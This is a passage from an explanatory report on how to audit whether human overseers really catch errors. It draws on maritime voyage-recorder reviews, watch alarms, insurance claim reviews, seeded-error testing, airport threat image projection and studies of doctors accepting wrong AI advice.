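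OCIMF gives an example of a ship with two ECDIS displays, both showing the radar picture laid over the chart. The radar echo of a jetty matched the charted jetty on one display but was visibly apart from it on the other. OCIMF thinks a replay in port would probably not have revealed this mismatch.

The images do not show whether anyone was looking at the screen. An officer can also open and close a window between two images. On some modern bridges, where one screen can switch between radar and chart, each display may be recorded only every 30 seconds. The audio fills some of the gaps, but a reviewer often can't tell who is speaking or where on the bridge they are. Some ships now have cameras that help with this.

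### Comparing on-board and remote assessment

In a remote assessment, someone who was not on board, such as a manager ashore or an outside company, reviews this data. OCIMF says this shows the crew in a more natural setting, without the influence of an assessor, and suits ships whose trading pattern makes a visit difficult. OCIMF also says on-board assessors are probably better at noticing how the team behaves and interacts, so remote reviews should not replace them. The Standard Club doubts that a remote review captures everything officers do on watch, especially in heavy traffic near a port.

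| | Assessor on board | Remote review |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the crew | They know someone is watching | No visitor on the bridge |
| Period covered | Usually two to five days | Any passage in the last 30 days, on newer recorders |
| Conversation | Sees who speaks to whom and can ask why | Hears voices but may not know whose |
| ECDIS settings | Can ask the officer to open any menu | Sees only what was on the screen |
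| Attention | Sees where the officer looks | Has to infer it |

The methods also work well together. A few weeks after an on-board assessment, a remote review can check whether the crew has corrected the faults the assessor found. It can also identify problems for the next assessor to look into.

What an audit reveals depends heavily on which hours the reviewer picks. According to OCIMF, companies normally review high-risk stretches such as canals, harbour approaches and crowded straits. This makes sense because accidents are most likely there, but the master or a pilot is often on the bridge as well. A company that reviewed only harbour approaches would learn little about the quiet night watches on which *Muros*, *Kaami* and *BBC Marmara* ran aground.

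### Comparing recordings with the logbook

Auditors can also use recordings to check the written records. CHIRP's *Voyage Data Recorder (VDR) issues* describes a company that compared passage plans, bridge logbooks and recorder data across its fleet. According to a checklist on one ship, the officers had verified the position at anchor by taking bearings of fixed marks, but the recorder data contained nothing to support this. The audit found similar problems on all the company's ships.

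This does not prove that the officers invented the bearings, because an officer can take a bearing by eye with a compass and leave no trace on the recorder. Other findings in the same audit were firmer. The radar playback showed other vessels passing closer than the master's standing orders allowed, and one of the radars was off at a critical point during anchorage. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a check would have left a trace before concluding that nobody made it.

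Even with good recordings, an audit depends on how well the auditor interprets them. The auditor whom CHIRP's advisers criticised for missing what the findings meant when taken together had also used recorder data.

### Searching the recordings automatically

Nobody can watch 30 days of recordings from every ship in a fleet, but software can search them for particular events, such as an emergency reversal of the engines or a close encounter with another vessel. In one of OCIMF's examples, a tanker operator required at least five metres of water under the keel at normal service speed. The software flagged an arrival in which the ship kept up its speed for about 20 minutes with only about three metres. The company then had to work out whether this happened on every visit to that terminal or only with certain masters, pilots or tides.

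Unlike accident reports, recordings also cover the voyages on which the crew took the same risks and arrived safely.

OCIMF's best example comes from a ferry company that wanted to know whether its masters gave the ship enough time to respond to commands. A rudder or propeller takes time to act, and a master who reverses an order too soon never finds out what that order would have done. The software calculated a "Response Deviation Indicator" for the propeller pitch and the rudder on each side of the ship over eight consecutive entries to the same port. The indicator was high when a master countermanded an order before it could take effect.

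The indicator was higher on every other entry, when one master, "Master A", was in charge. This master had been in command when the same ship ran aground at that port, in strong wind and tide, because of inappropriate use of the controls. Nobody in the company had realised that the problem persisted. The company arranged for the master to be retrained.

Eight entries is a small sample, but the ship and port were the same each time, so neither can explain the difference. If the master had no effect, the chance of the four highest values all falling on Master A's four entries would be 1 in 70. Wind and tide could still have contributed, but only if they alternated along with the masters. No certificate would have revealed the problem, and an assessor on board for a single arrival could easily have attributed it to a bad day.

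The ferry master was controlling the ship, so the indicator measured ship handling rather than oversight. A similar rule could measure how an overseer responds to alarms. After *BBC Marmara* missed a turn, the cross-track alarm sounded 15 times before the ship changed course, more than an hour before the grounding. Software that counted unanswered alarms would have flagged this. But it would estimate *d* only for errors that set off an alarm, and on *Ovit*, *Muros* and *Kaami* the alarms that mattered were silent.

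### Missing data and privacy

Recorders also fail, and companies that look at the data only after an accident often discover the fault too late. OCIMF reports many cases in which a whole source of data turned out to be missing or wrong, despite the required annual test. Regular remote reviews catch such faults early. On *BBC Marmara*, the watch alarm was not connected to the recorder, so a reviewer could not have told from the data whether the alarm was on. Silence on the audio would not have shown that it was off, because the alarm makes no sound if the officer resets it in time.

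Thirty days of bridge audio also contains a lot of private conversation. OCIMF advises companies to protect recordings as personal data while still allowing remote assessments. A crew that expects the employer to listen might also talk less on the bridge, and officers rely partly on talking to catch one another's mistakes. On-board assessors promise that nothing they see will lead to discipline, and it might be worth extending that promise to recordings.

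### What the watch alarm measures

The watch alarm monitors the overseer continuously and needs no assessor. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) sets out how it works:

1. A timer runs for between 3 and 12 minutes, as the master chooses.
2. When it runs out, a light flashes on the bridge.
3. If nobody responds within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge.
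4. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds where the master or a back-up officer is.
5. After a further 90 seconds, or up to 3 minutes on larger ships, it sounds for other crew members who could help.

A single action by the watchkeeper, such as pressing a button, stops the sequence and restarts the timer. Holding the button down does not extend the time. Other bridge equipment, such as the radar's trackball, can also send the reset signal. At the longest setting, an officer could be unconscious for twelve and a half minutes before the alarm reached the master, and a ship at 16 knots would travel 3.3 nautical miles in that time.

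IMO states that the watch alarm monitors the officer's "awareness", but it registers only an action. On *Muros*, it registered the lookout pressing the button while the second officer may have been dozing. The action need not be deliberate. JTSB, Japan's transport safety board, describes a cargo ship whose watch alarm used a motion sensor pointed lower than the manufacturer recommended. The sensor probably kept detecting the body and leg movements of the master, who had fallen asleep in his chair. The alarm stayed silent, and the ship hit another vessel.

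In another JTSB case, the alarm was on and set to seven minutes, but the master of a small tanker fell asleep and the ship hit a reef before the seven minutes were up. The operator then shortened the interval to three minutes. A short interval helps against sleep, but it also makes a tired officer press a button twenty times an hour, which is one reason crews switch the alarm off.

An auditor can thus treat a disabled watch alarm as a useful warning sign, but can conclude little about supervision from one that is on. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) reports that 20 of 81 collisions, groundings and contacts MAIB had investigated since 2009 involved a disabled watch alarm, a sole watchkeeper at night or in poor visibility, or both. The other 61, about three quarters, involved neither. The alarm's basic design is not about to change, since a draft of the international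 test standard, IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), still incorporates the 2002 requirements.

### People who review automated decisions in offices

Office software can log what a reviewer does at almost no cost. The usual measures are how long the reviewer spends on each case, how often they override the system and which documents they open. Like recorder data, these logs cover ordinary days as well as failures.

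Cigna, a large American health insurer, used software to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the diagnoses for which the company would pay for that test or treatment. If they did not match, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denial. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, with an average review time of 1.2 seconds per claim. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

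One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, the denials would take about 40 hours. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, several times what anyone works in two months. An auditor could have concluded from the number of denials alone that this doctor was not reading the files.

Cigna disputes the reporting. It says the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and lets doctors resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. It also says medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match. But the doctor's signature adds nothing to the software's decision if matching the codes is enough to settle a claim, and 1.2 seconds is far too short to exercise medical judgment if the claim calls for it.

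Complaints would not have revealed how often the denials were wrong, because Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who appealed was a physician whose doctor had ordered a $350 vitamin D test. Cigna upheld its denial, but an independent reviewer later found the test medically necessary. This is a single case, and the true error rate is unknown.

A review time too short for reading the evidence is strong proof of nominal oversight, but a longer time is much weaker proof of substantive oversight, because a reviewer can leave a case open while doing something else, or the employer may have set the time in advance. A follow-up report reposted by PNHP, a physicians' campaign group, described Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for a decision on whether to approve treatment in advance. Some medical directors objected that they could not do these cases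 well in that time. An auditor who saw an average close to four minutes would mostly be measuring Cigna's target.

Logs of which documents a reviewer opened have a similar weakness. If the benefits clerk never opened the applicant's file, the clerk cannot have checked the income against it, but opening the file doesn't prove that the clerk checked it. The second officer of *Muros* had the list of route warnings on her screen, with Haisborough Sand on it, and closed it without finding the danger, yet anyone relying on a log of opened windows would have counted this as a check.

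### Why approval rates mislead

The override rate is the easiest of these measures to collect, and the approval rate is one minus the override rate. Suppose again that 10 out of 1,000 decisions are wrong. A careful overseer has *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01. A second overseer rejects 2% of cases at random without looking at them.

| | Careful overseer | Random overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions rejected | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 |
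| Right decisions rejected | 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 | 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 |
| Total rejected | 18.9 | 20 |
| Approval rate | 98.1% | 98.0% |

The approval rates are almost identical. In general, if a share *p* of the decisions is wrong, the override rate is

*r* = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

With *p* = 1% and *r* = 1.89%, as for the careful overseer, *d* could be anything from 0 (if *f* is about 1.9%) to 1 (if *f* is about 0.9%). An uncertainty of one percentage point in *f* is therefore enough to leave *d* completely undetermined. The same applies to people who approve the actions of AI agents.

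An extremely high approval rate can still be strong evidence of poor oversight. If an overseer approved all 1,000 decisions and 10 of them turn out to be wrong, the overseer caught none of the errors.

An auditor can learn more by rechecking the rejected decisions. About half of the careful overseer's 19 rejections are justified, compared with about 1% of the random overseer's 20. Rechecking them takes little work and quickly exposes someone who rejects at random. It does not measure *d*, because an overseer who rejects a single blatant error and approves everything else has a perfect record on rejections but a *d* of 0.1.

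To estimate *d*, the auditor also has to look for errors among the approved decisions, where they are rare. The careful overseer let one error through and the random overseer nearly ten. Even if the auditor rechecks 100 of the random overseer's approvals, the chance of finding no errors is roughly one in three. Some auditors therefore prefer to plant known errors.

Researchers can avoid the problem in experiments, where they know the right answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates separately how often people accept correct and incorrect AI advice, counting only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The restriction matters because someone who already agreed with the AI may not have relied on its advice. To do the same, an office would need to record the reviewer's own answer before showing the system's and find out later which was right, but few ordinary logs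 contain either piece of information.

### Gaming the measures

Reviewers who know how their employer measures them can adapt. If managers look for a minimum review time, reviewers can wait before clicking, and if managers distrust high approval rates, reviewers can reject a few more cases. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers tests of how well people work with AI, warns that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, and recommends also counting the correct statements they wrongly change. An employer who rewards overrides without checking whether they were justified creates the same incentive, which harms applicants when reviewers reject correct decisions about them.

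An overseer can also easily satisfy all the measures together. The random overseer could open every file, leave it on the screen for a minute and then reject one case in fifty. The log would show reasonable review times, opened evidence and a 98% approval rate, but on average this overseer would miss 9.8 of the 10 errors.

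## The case for testing the overseer with known errors

An auditor can test whether an overseer catches errors by placing a known, harmless error, called a seeded error, in the overseer's work. In the benefits office, the auditor could take a correct letter, change the income so that it no longer matches the applicant's file, and put the letter back among the others. If the clerk approves the letter, the auditor withdraws it before it reaches the applicant.

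The argument for testing with known errors is that oversight is the ability to catch errors, so an audit should measure the detection rate, *d*, directly. An auditor who plants the errors knows where they are and does not have to wait for errors to occur naturally.

NASA already requires this kind of proof from inspectors who look for cracks in metal. For critical parts of crewed spacecraft, the inspector and method together must find at least 90% of flaws, with 95% confidence. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes one accepted test for methods without an established record. The inspector examines at least 29 specimens with artificial flaws of a known size, along with others that have none.

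### How many errors an auditor needs

A few seeded errors are enough to distinguish the careful overseer with *d* = 0.9 from the one who rejects 2% of cases at random, even though their approval rates were almost identical. If an auditor gives each of them three seeded errors, the careful overseer misses all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and the random overseer does so with probability 0.98³ = 0.94.

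Three misses rule out a mediocre overseer less strongly than a careful one, because someone who catches half of all errors (*d* = 0.5) misses all three one time in eight. Among 1,000 careful overseers, about one would also miss all three by bad luck, so it makes sense to plant a few more errors before accusing anyone.

It takes many more seeds to show that an overseer is good. Someone whose *d* is exactly 0.9 catches *n* errors in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This is still 0.052 after 28 errors and drops to 0.047 after 29. An auditor who sees 29 catches without a miss can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that *d* is at least 0.9. The number rises quickly with the standard:

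| Detection rate to be shown, with 95% confidence | Catches needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 5 |
| At least 0.8 | 14 |
| At least 0.9 | 29 |
| At least 0.95 | 59 |
| At least 0.99 | 299 |

An overseer can miss one of 46 known errors, or two of 61, and still show a *d* of 0.9, according to AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of an engineering handbook on damage-tolerant design.

Good overseers can easily fail this test. Someone with *d* = 0.95 has only a 23% chance of catching 29 errors in a row, and an even chance requires a *d* of about 0.976. Failing therefore doesn't show that *d* is below 0.9. Even if an overseer passes, the result may not apply to other kinds of error. AFGROW objects that a test with cracks of one size gives little information about other sizes, and similarly, a clerk who catches 29 wrong incomes might still miss a wrong date.

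If a clerk reviews 100 letters a day and one in 100 is a seed, testing that clerk with 29 seeds takes 29 working days. Giving one seed to each of 30 clerks is quicker, but it estimates only their average catch rate. If 27 clerks catch every error and three catch none, the average is 0.9, which hides the three.

A clerk who rejects every letter would catch all 29 errors, so the auditor must also measure the false-intervention rate, *f*. NASA's guidebook uses unflawed specimens for this. To show with 95% confidence that *f* is no more than 1%, an inspector would have to pass 299 of them without a false alarm. In an office this is easier than it sounds, because most ordinary work is correct and the auditor only needs to recheck what the clerk rejects.

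### Simulator tests

Instructors can disable a ship's position source in a simulator, which nobody could safely do in a busy strait. Pipchenko, Burenkov and colleagues (2021) report in *Identification of Weak Links in the ECDIS* how 105 deck officers handled such a simulated failure at a maritime academy in Odesa. The officers had spent an average of almost 22 years at sea, and all had completed the general ECDIS course.

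Each officer took a 236-metre car carrier east through the Singapore Strait in daylight and good visibility. A few minutes into the exercise, both electronic position sensors failed without warning. The ECDIS no longer had data on the ship's position or on its course and speed over the ground. The radar still worked, and an officer could have used it to fix the position. Officers who failed tried again, with a maximum of three attempts in total.

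| Outcome | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grounding | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss with a ship or hazard | 89 | 10 | 2 |
| Safe passage | 12 | 81 | 10 |
| Officers taking part | 105 | 93 | 12 |

Only 11% of the officers got through safely the first time. The instructors found that 88% did not notice the failure until the last moment. Most of these officers carried on for about 15 minutes, until the ship ran aground or passed too close to a hazard called Batu Berhanti. They all held ECDIS certificates, which is what a records audit would have shown.

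On the second attempt, 87% of the remaining officers succeeded. Most of them evidently could navigate without satellite positions once they had met the problem, so the first time they mainly had trouble noticing it. The improvement also shows how much less informative a test is when people know what is coming. An auditor who saw only the second attempt would have thought these officers were well prepared for a failure that most of them had just missed.

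*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) reports a British experiment that used a subtler fault. It tested 60 seafarers, half of them qualified officers and half cadets with at least a year at sea. Each kept a 30-minute watch in a bridge simulator with the autopilot on, paperwork to fill in and routine alarms every five minutes. After twelve and a half minutes, the gyrocompass that guided the autopilot began to drift by one degree a minute. The ship turned to port, but the display that used this compass still showed the original heading of 270°. A second gyrocompass and the electronic chart display (ECDIS) showed the true course.

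Twelve and a half minutes later, an alarm sounded because the ship had exceeded its cross-track limit. Nine of the 60 participants had noticed the fault by then, and another nine noticed it afterwards, so *d* was 15% without the alarm and 30% with it. Only three people diagnosed the fault fully.

Just before the exercise, each participant watched one of two five-minute videos. One covered the autopilot, ECDIS and radar, and the other covered situational awareness, automation bias and complacency. Three of the 30 people who watched the technical video noticed the fault, compared with 15 of the 30 who watched the other. This is a large effect for five minutes of training, but the video may have led people to expect a fault. Nobody tested the participants again a week later to see whether the effect lasted.

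Both exercises gave every participant a fault, so they measure *d* but not *f*. Participants were also in a simulator, where people tend to be more alert than on a quiet night at sea, so *d* on a real watch could be even lower. *Proposed addition of navigational competence to navigate safely* (2023), a submission to the IMO by the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO, reports that auditors on real voyages sometimes saw experienced officers fail to recognise that the ECDIS had lost its satellite input, but it gives no numbers.

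### False weapons in airport baggage

Airports have made seeding part of everyday work. The people who screen cabin baggage almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe the procedure:

1. The software picks between 1% and 4% of bags and adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item at a random position.
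2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
3. The screen immediately shows whether the item was a projection.
4. If it was, the screener examines the same bag again without the false image. If it was not, staff inspect the bag further.

If the screener does not respond to the test image in time, a message reports the miss (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). No real weapon is involved, so missing the image cannot put one on an aircraft.

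Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones, using a measure called reliability, the share of the variation in scores due to real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression or comparing groups. For decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

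Reliability grows with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the first six months, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7. Raising it to 0.9 requires about 3.9 times as many images (*k*), or roughly 360. This is far more than the 29 catches that can establish a *d* of 0.9, because ranking people who are all fairly good is harder than finding out whether one of them meets a fixed standard.

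The researchers then checked whether the scores predicted results in the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. In 1,184 of these tests, screeners found the item 79% of the time. A screener whose score on the false images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores were useful but imprecise predictors. An earlier study by other researchers had found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in a second.

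A serious gap in the airport's data is that the system recorded only the total number of rejections, which included many for ordinary reasons, such as a bottle of water. Buser and colleagues therefore could not calculate *f* or rule out that some of the high scorers simply pressed the button more often.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice from an AI

Medical researchers use known errors to study how doctors supervise AI. They give doctors cases with established answers, let an AI advise them, and count how often the doctors reject wrong advice.

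Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists in Munich check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI's markings and once without. Ten scans contained at least one false marking that the AI had made in routine use. The radiologists did not know how many there were.

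For each artery, the radiologists rated how likely an aneurysm was. The three least experienced rated the falsely marked places "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the middle group and stayed at 19 for the three most experienced. A reader who moved from "certainly not" to "likely not" was still rejecting the AI's finding, so these figures overstate how often readers were fooled. But the least experienced readers recommended a follow-up scan in 21 of 30 readings with the AI, up from 9 without it. In practice, those extra scans would have taken up patients' time and worried them.

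The same inexperienced readers found all of the true aneurysms with the AI's help and 69% without it. All three groups also read faster with it. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they did not believe, because of the legal risk. An auditor would count such a follow-up as a missed error, although the doctor had noticed the error.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

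| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The suggestions did not come from an actual AI and were wrong much more often than a usable product's would be, so the figures do not apply directly to hospitals.

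In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians who treat skin disease on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could change their own.

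Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where the physician started with the right answer and the model was wrong, the physician switched to a wrong answer 17 times and kept the right one 31 times (64.6%). An employer who measured only overall accuracy would miss these switches and conclude that the doctors and the AI worked well together. The 64.6% figure is a generous estimate of *d*, because it leaves out the cases in which the physician did not know the answer at the start.

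The physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the cited passages supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one passage seemed to support it. The groups are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so some of the gap may come from harder questions. Even so, the citations were supposed to help the physicians check the model's answers, and they may have persuaded them to accept wrong ones.

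Training people to use AI critically may not solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If they did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, they scored only about 62% on the three with errors. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

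Other experiments have found much smaller effects:

- In a trial of AI assistance for lung pathology, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. By a strict definition, adopting its error did harm in 12 of them, as *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports.
- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.
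- In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

Qualified people reject wrong advice most of the time in some settings and rarely in others. Experience helps, but it does not explain all of the difference. An employer can't look up a typical *d* and assume it applies to its own overseers, which is a good reason to test them.

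### Seeds that are too easy or too familiar

Critics of seeding doubt that planted errors resemble real ones. Airport screeners scored higher on the false images than in the covert tests. In a survey that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners said that about a third of the images looked unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images may undermine the method.

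If the seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones, the measured *d* is too high. An overseer who misses them would probably miss real errors too, but one who catches them may still miss real errors. Auditors can narrow this gap by using errors the system has made, as the Munich researchers did, and by choosing ones that look convincing. In the dermatology experiment, an auditor who used only wrong answers without apparent support would have put *d* at 92%, compared with 35% for wrong answers that seemed well supported.

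People also learn to recognise the seeds. At the European airport, the average score on false images rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images too often. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of them when the average score approaches 90%, starting with the easiest.

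Another remedy is to make the test look like an ordinary case. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center added 317 prepared blood samples to its alcohol-testing work between September 2015 and July 2018. The analysts were not supposed to know which cases were tests. Eighty-nine of the samples contained no alcohol, and the laboratory reported all of them as negative. With no false alarms in 89 attempts, an auditor can be 95% confident that *f* is below about 3.3%.

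### Rare errors

People miss rare things more often than common ones. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) compared mammogram readers' performance when half the cases had cancer and when only 1% did. At 1%, the readers missed cancers that they found at 50%. The experiments with AI advice therefore probably overstate how well doctors catch its errors, because the advice was wrong much more often than it would be in a good product. The lung pathology trial is a partial exception, since its AI was wrong only 2.3% of the time and following it still seldom led the doctors into error.

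Seeding has the same problem, because it makes errors more common. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong and the auditor seeds errors at a rate of 3%, the overseer sees about 30 seeded errors for every real one. The measured *d* then describes overseers who expect to find errors, and it could fall once the seeding stops.

Airports deal with this by never stopping the tests. The false images are partly meant to keep screeners used to seeing weapons, so the test may improve the performance it measures. The evidence for this benefit is mixed. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted extra test cases into a simulated screening task and compared the results with ordinary double reading, in which two people check each image. The test cases changed how readily people reported a tumour, but there was no convincing evidence that they made people better at telling tumours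 from healthy tissue. Someone who only reports more tumours raises both *d* and *f*.

Constant seeding may also lead a screener who has only ever found false weapons to treat every suspicious item as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that such a screener may assume a bag is safe as soon as the system indicates that it contains no false image. At that moment the suspicious item is most likely to be real. They therefore recommend keeping the covert tests, which use physical objects and also cover hand searches.

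### Trust

Overseers may resent an employer who secretly plants errors in their work, especially if a miss can cost them money. The EU requires extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. An overseer who keeps finding planted errors may also conclude that the automated system is unreliable and start to reject correct work.

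Employers can reduce the resentment by telling overseers that they use seeds, but not when. The airport's screeners knew that the false images measured their performance. Revealing each seed straight after the decision also helps, because the overseer learns from it and does not blame the system for an error it did not make.

The employer should also collect enough results before acting on them. In the last six months of the airport study, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer than that. Ranking them for a bonus would have rewarded a good deal of luck. An employer that only wants to find people who catch nothing needs far fewer seeded errors and need not act on anyone else's results.

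### Keeping seeded errors harmless

A seed can do real damage if it escapes. If the clerk approves the altered letter and the auditor forgets about it, the applicant may lose money because of a test. A safe programme needs several precautions:

- The system should block every seed automatically, whatever the overseer decides. The altered letter should be unable to leave the office even if the auditor is ill that day.
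- Someone other than the overseer should keep a list of the seeds and their correct answers, and account for each one at the end of the day.
- After each seed, the overseer should deal with the original case afresh, as airport screeners do with the bag.
- Catching the seed must be harmless too. A clerk who spots the wrong income might telephone the applicant, and an officer who turns away from an imaginary shoal could hit a real ship.
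- The auditor should pause the seeding during emergencies and unusually busy periods, when the time spent on a false error could cause the overseer to miss a real one.

On a ship, this usually means testing in a simulator or in port. An assessor could copy the planned route, move one waypoint so a leg crosses a shoal, and ask the officer who normally approves routes to check the copy. Before departure, the assessor deletes the copy and confirms with the master that the original is loaded in the ECDIS. The officer will know this is a test and will probably look harder than usual, so the assessor learns more if the officer misses the error than if the officer catches it.

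## The case for auditing the design of the job, not the person

A seeded error can show that a clerk misses wrong incomes, but not why. If the clerk has two minutes for each letter and cannot open the applicant's file, a replacement will probably miss them too. People who favour auditing the design of the job argue that nominal oversight usually comes from conditions like these, which the organisation chose and the overseer cannot change, so an employer who only grades overseers will keep finding ones who perform badly.

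### What automation leaves for people to do

The psychologist Bainbridge gave the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mostly with examples from industrial control rooms. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the rest, which in practice means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at watching something where very little happens. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot do it effectively for more than about half an hour, and a ship's watch often lasts four hours. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. On *Royal Majesty*, nobody noticed for about 33 hours that the position alarm had become useless. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people "can write down numbers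 without noticing what they are".

Checking the system's decisions is a different problem. A company usually installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to confirm that it decided well. The person cannot follow the calculation as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". That is too strong when a result is easier to check than to produce. For example, a clerk can compare the income in a letter with the income in a file, however the computer arrived at it. Bainbridge's description is more convincing for results such as risk scores, which the overseer has no simple way to verify.

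Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. After years of watching, a once-skilled operator may be a beginner again, and has to step in when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. The commanding officer of *Manawanui* had about 40 seconds, whereas Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process.

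The most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them time in a simulator. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, instead of compensating for a fault until it is out of control. But Bainbridge advises against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. This objection also applies to seeded errors, unless overseers learn straight away which errors were planted.

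### How the voyage looked to the officers of *Royal Majesty*

The US investigators wrote that the officers of *Royal Majesty* had missed many opportunities to detect the drift. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, instead retell the voyage using the principle of local rationality, which holds that people do what is reasonable given their knowledge, goals and limited resources. So they ask why each action made sense to the officer at the time.

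They distinguish available information from what an officer could realistically observe. The letters showing that the satellite signal was lost were about a sixth the size of the position figures, on a 7.5 by 9 centimetre screen behind a curtain. An officer went there to read the ship's position, which looked the same as ever. The short alarm had sounded during the busy first hour of the voyage, around the time the harbour pilot left the ship.

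The later mistakes also look more understandable from the officers' position. The radar echo that the chief officer took for the entrance buoy lay exactly where the radar map showed that buoy, so he probably thought two independent sources agreed. The second officer then reduced the radar's range from 12 to 6 miles, which is normal practice when approaching land. The master visited the bridge several times, checked the ship's progress and changed nothing, which the officers may have taken as approval.

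The shorter radar range also hid two Portuguese fishing vessels whose crews were trying to warn the ship. At 2042, more than an hour and a half before the grounding, one crew radioed a "cruise boat" without naming it, and then the two crews began talking to each other in Portuguese. A later call gave the ship's true position, which was 16.5 nautical miles from where the second officer believed he was. If he heard the call, he could easily have concluded that it was meant for another ship.

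Lützhöft and Dekker also point to decisions made ashore. The bridge system's manufacturer offered classroom and simulator courses, but the owners did not buy them and no regulation required them. The watchkeeping convention and the system's manual both included instructions for officers to cross-check positions, but the captain's bridge procedures did not.

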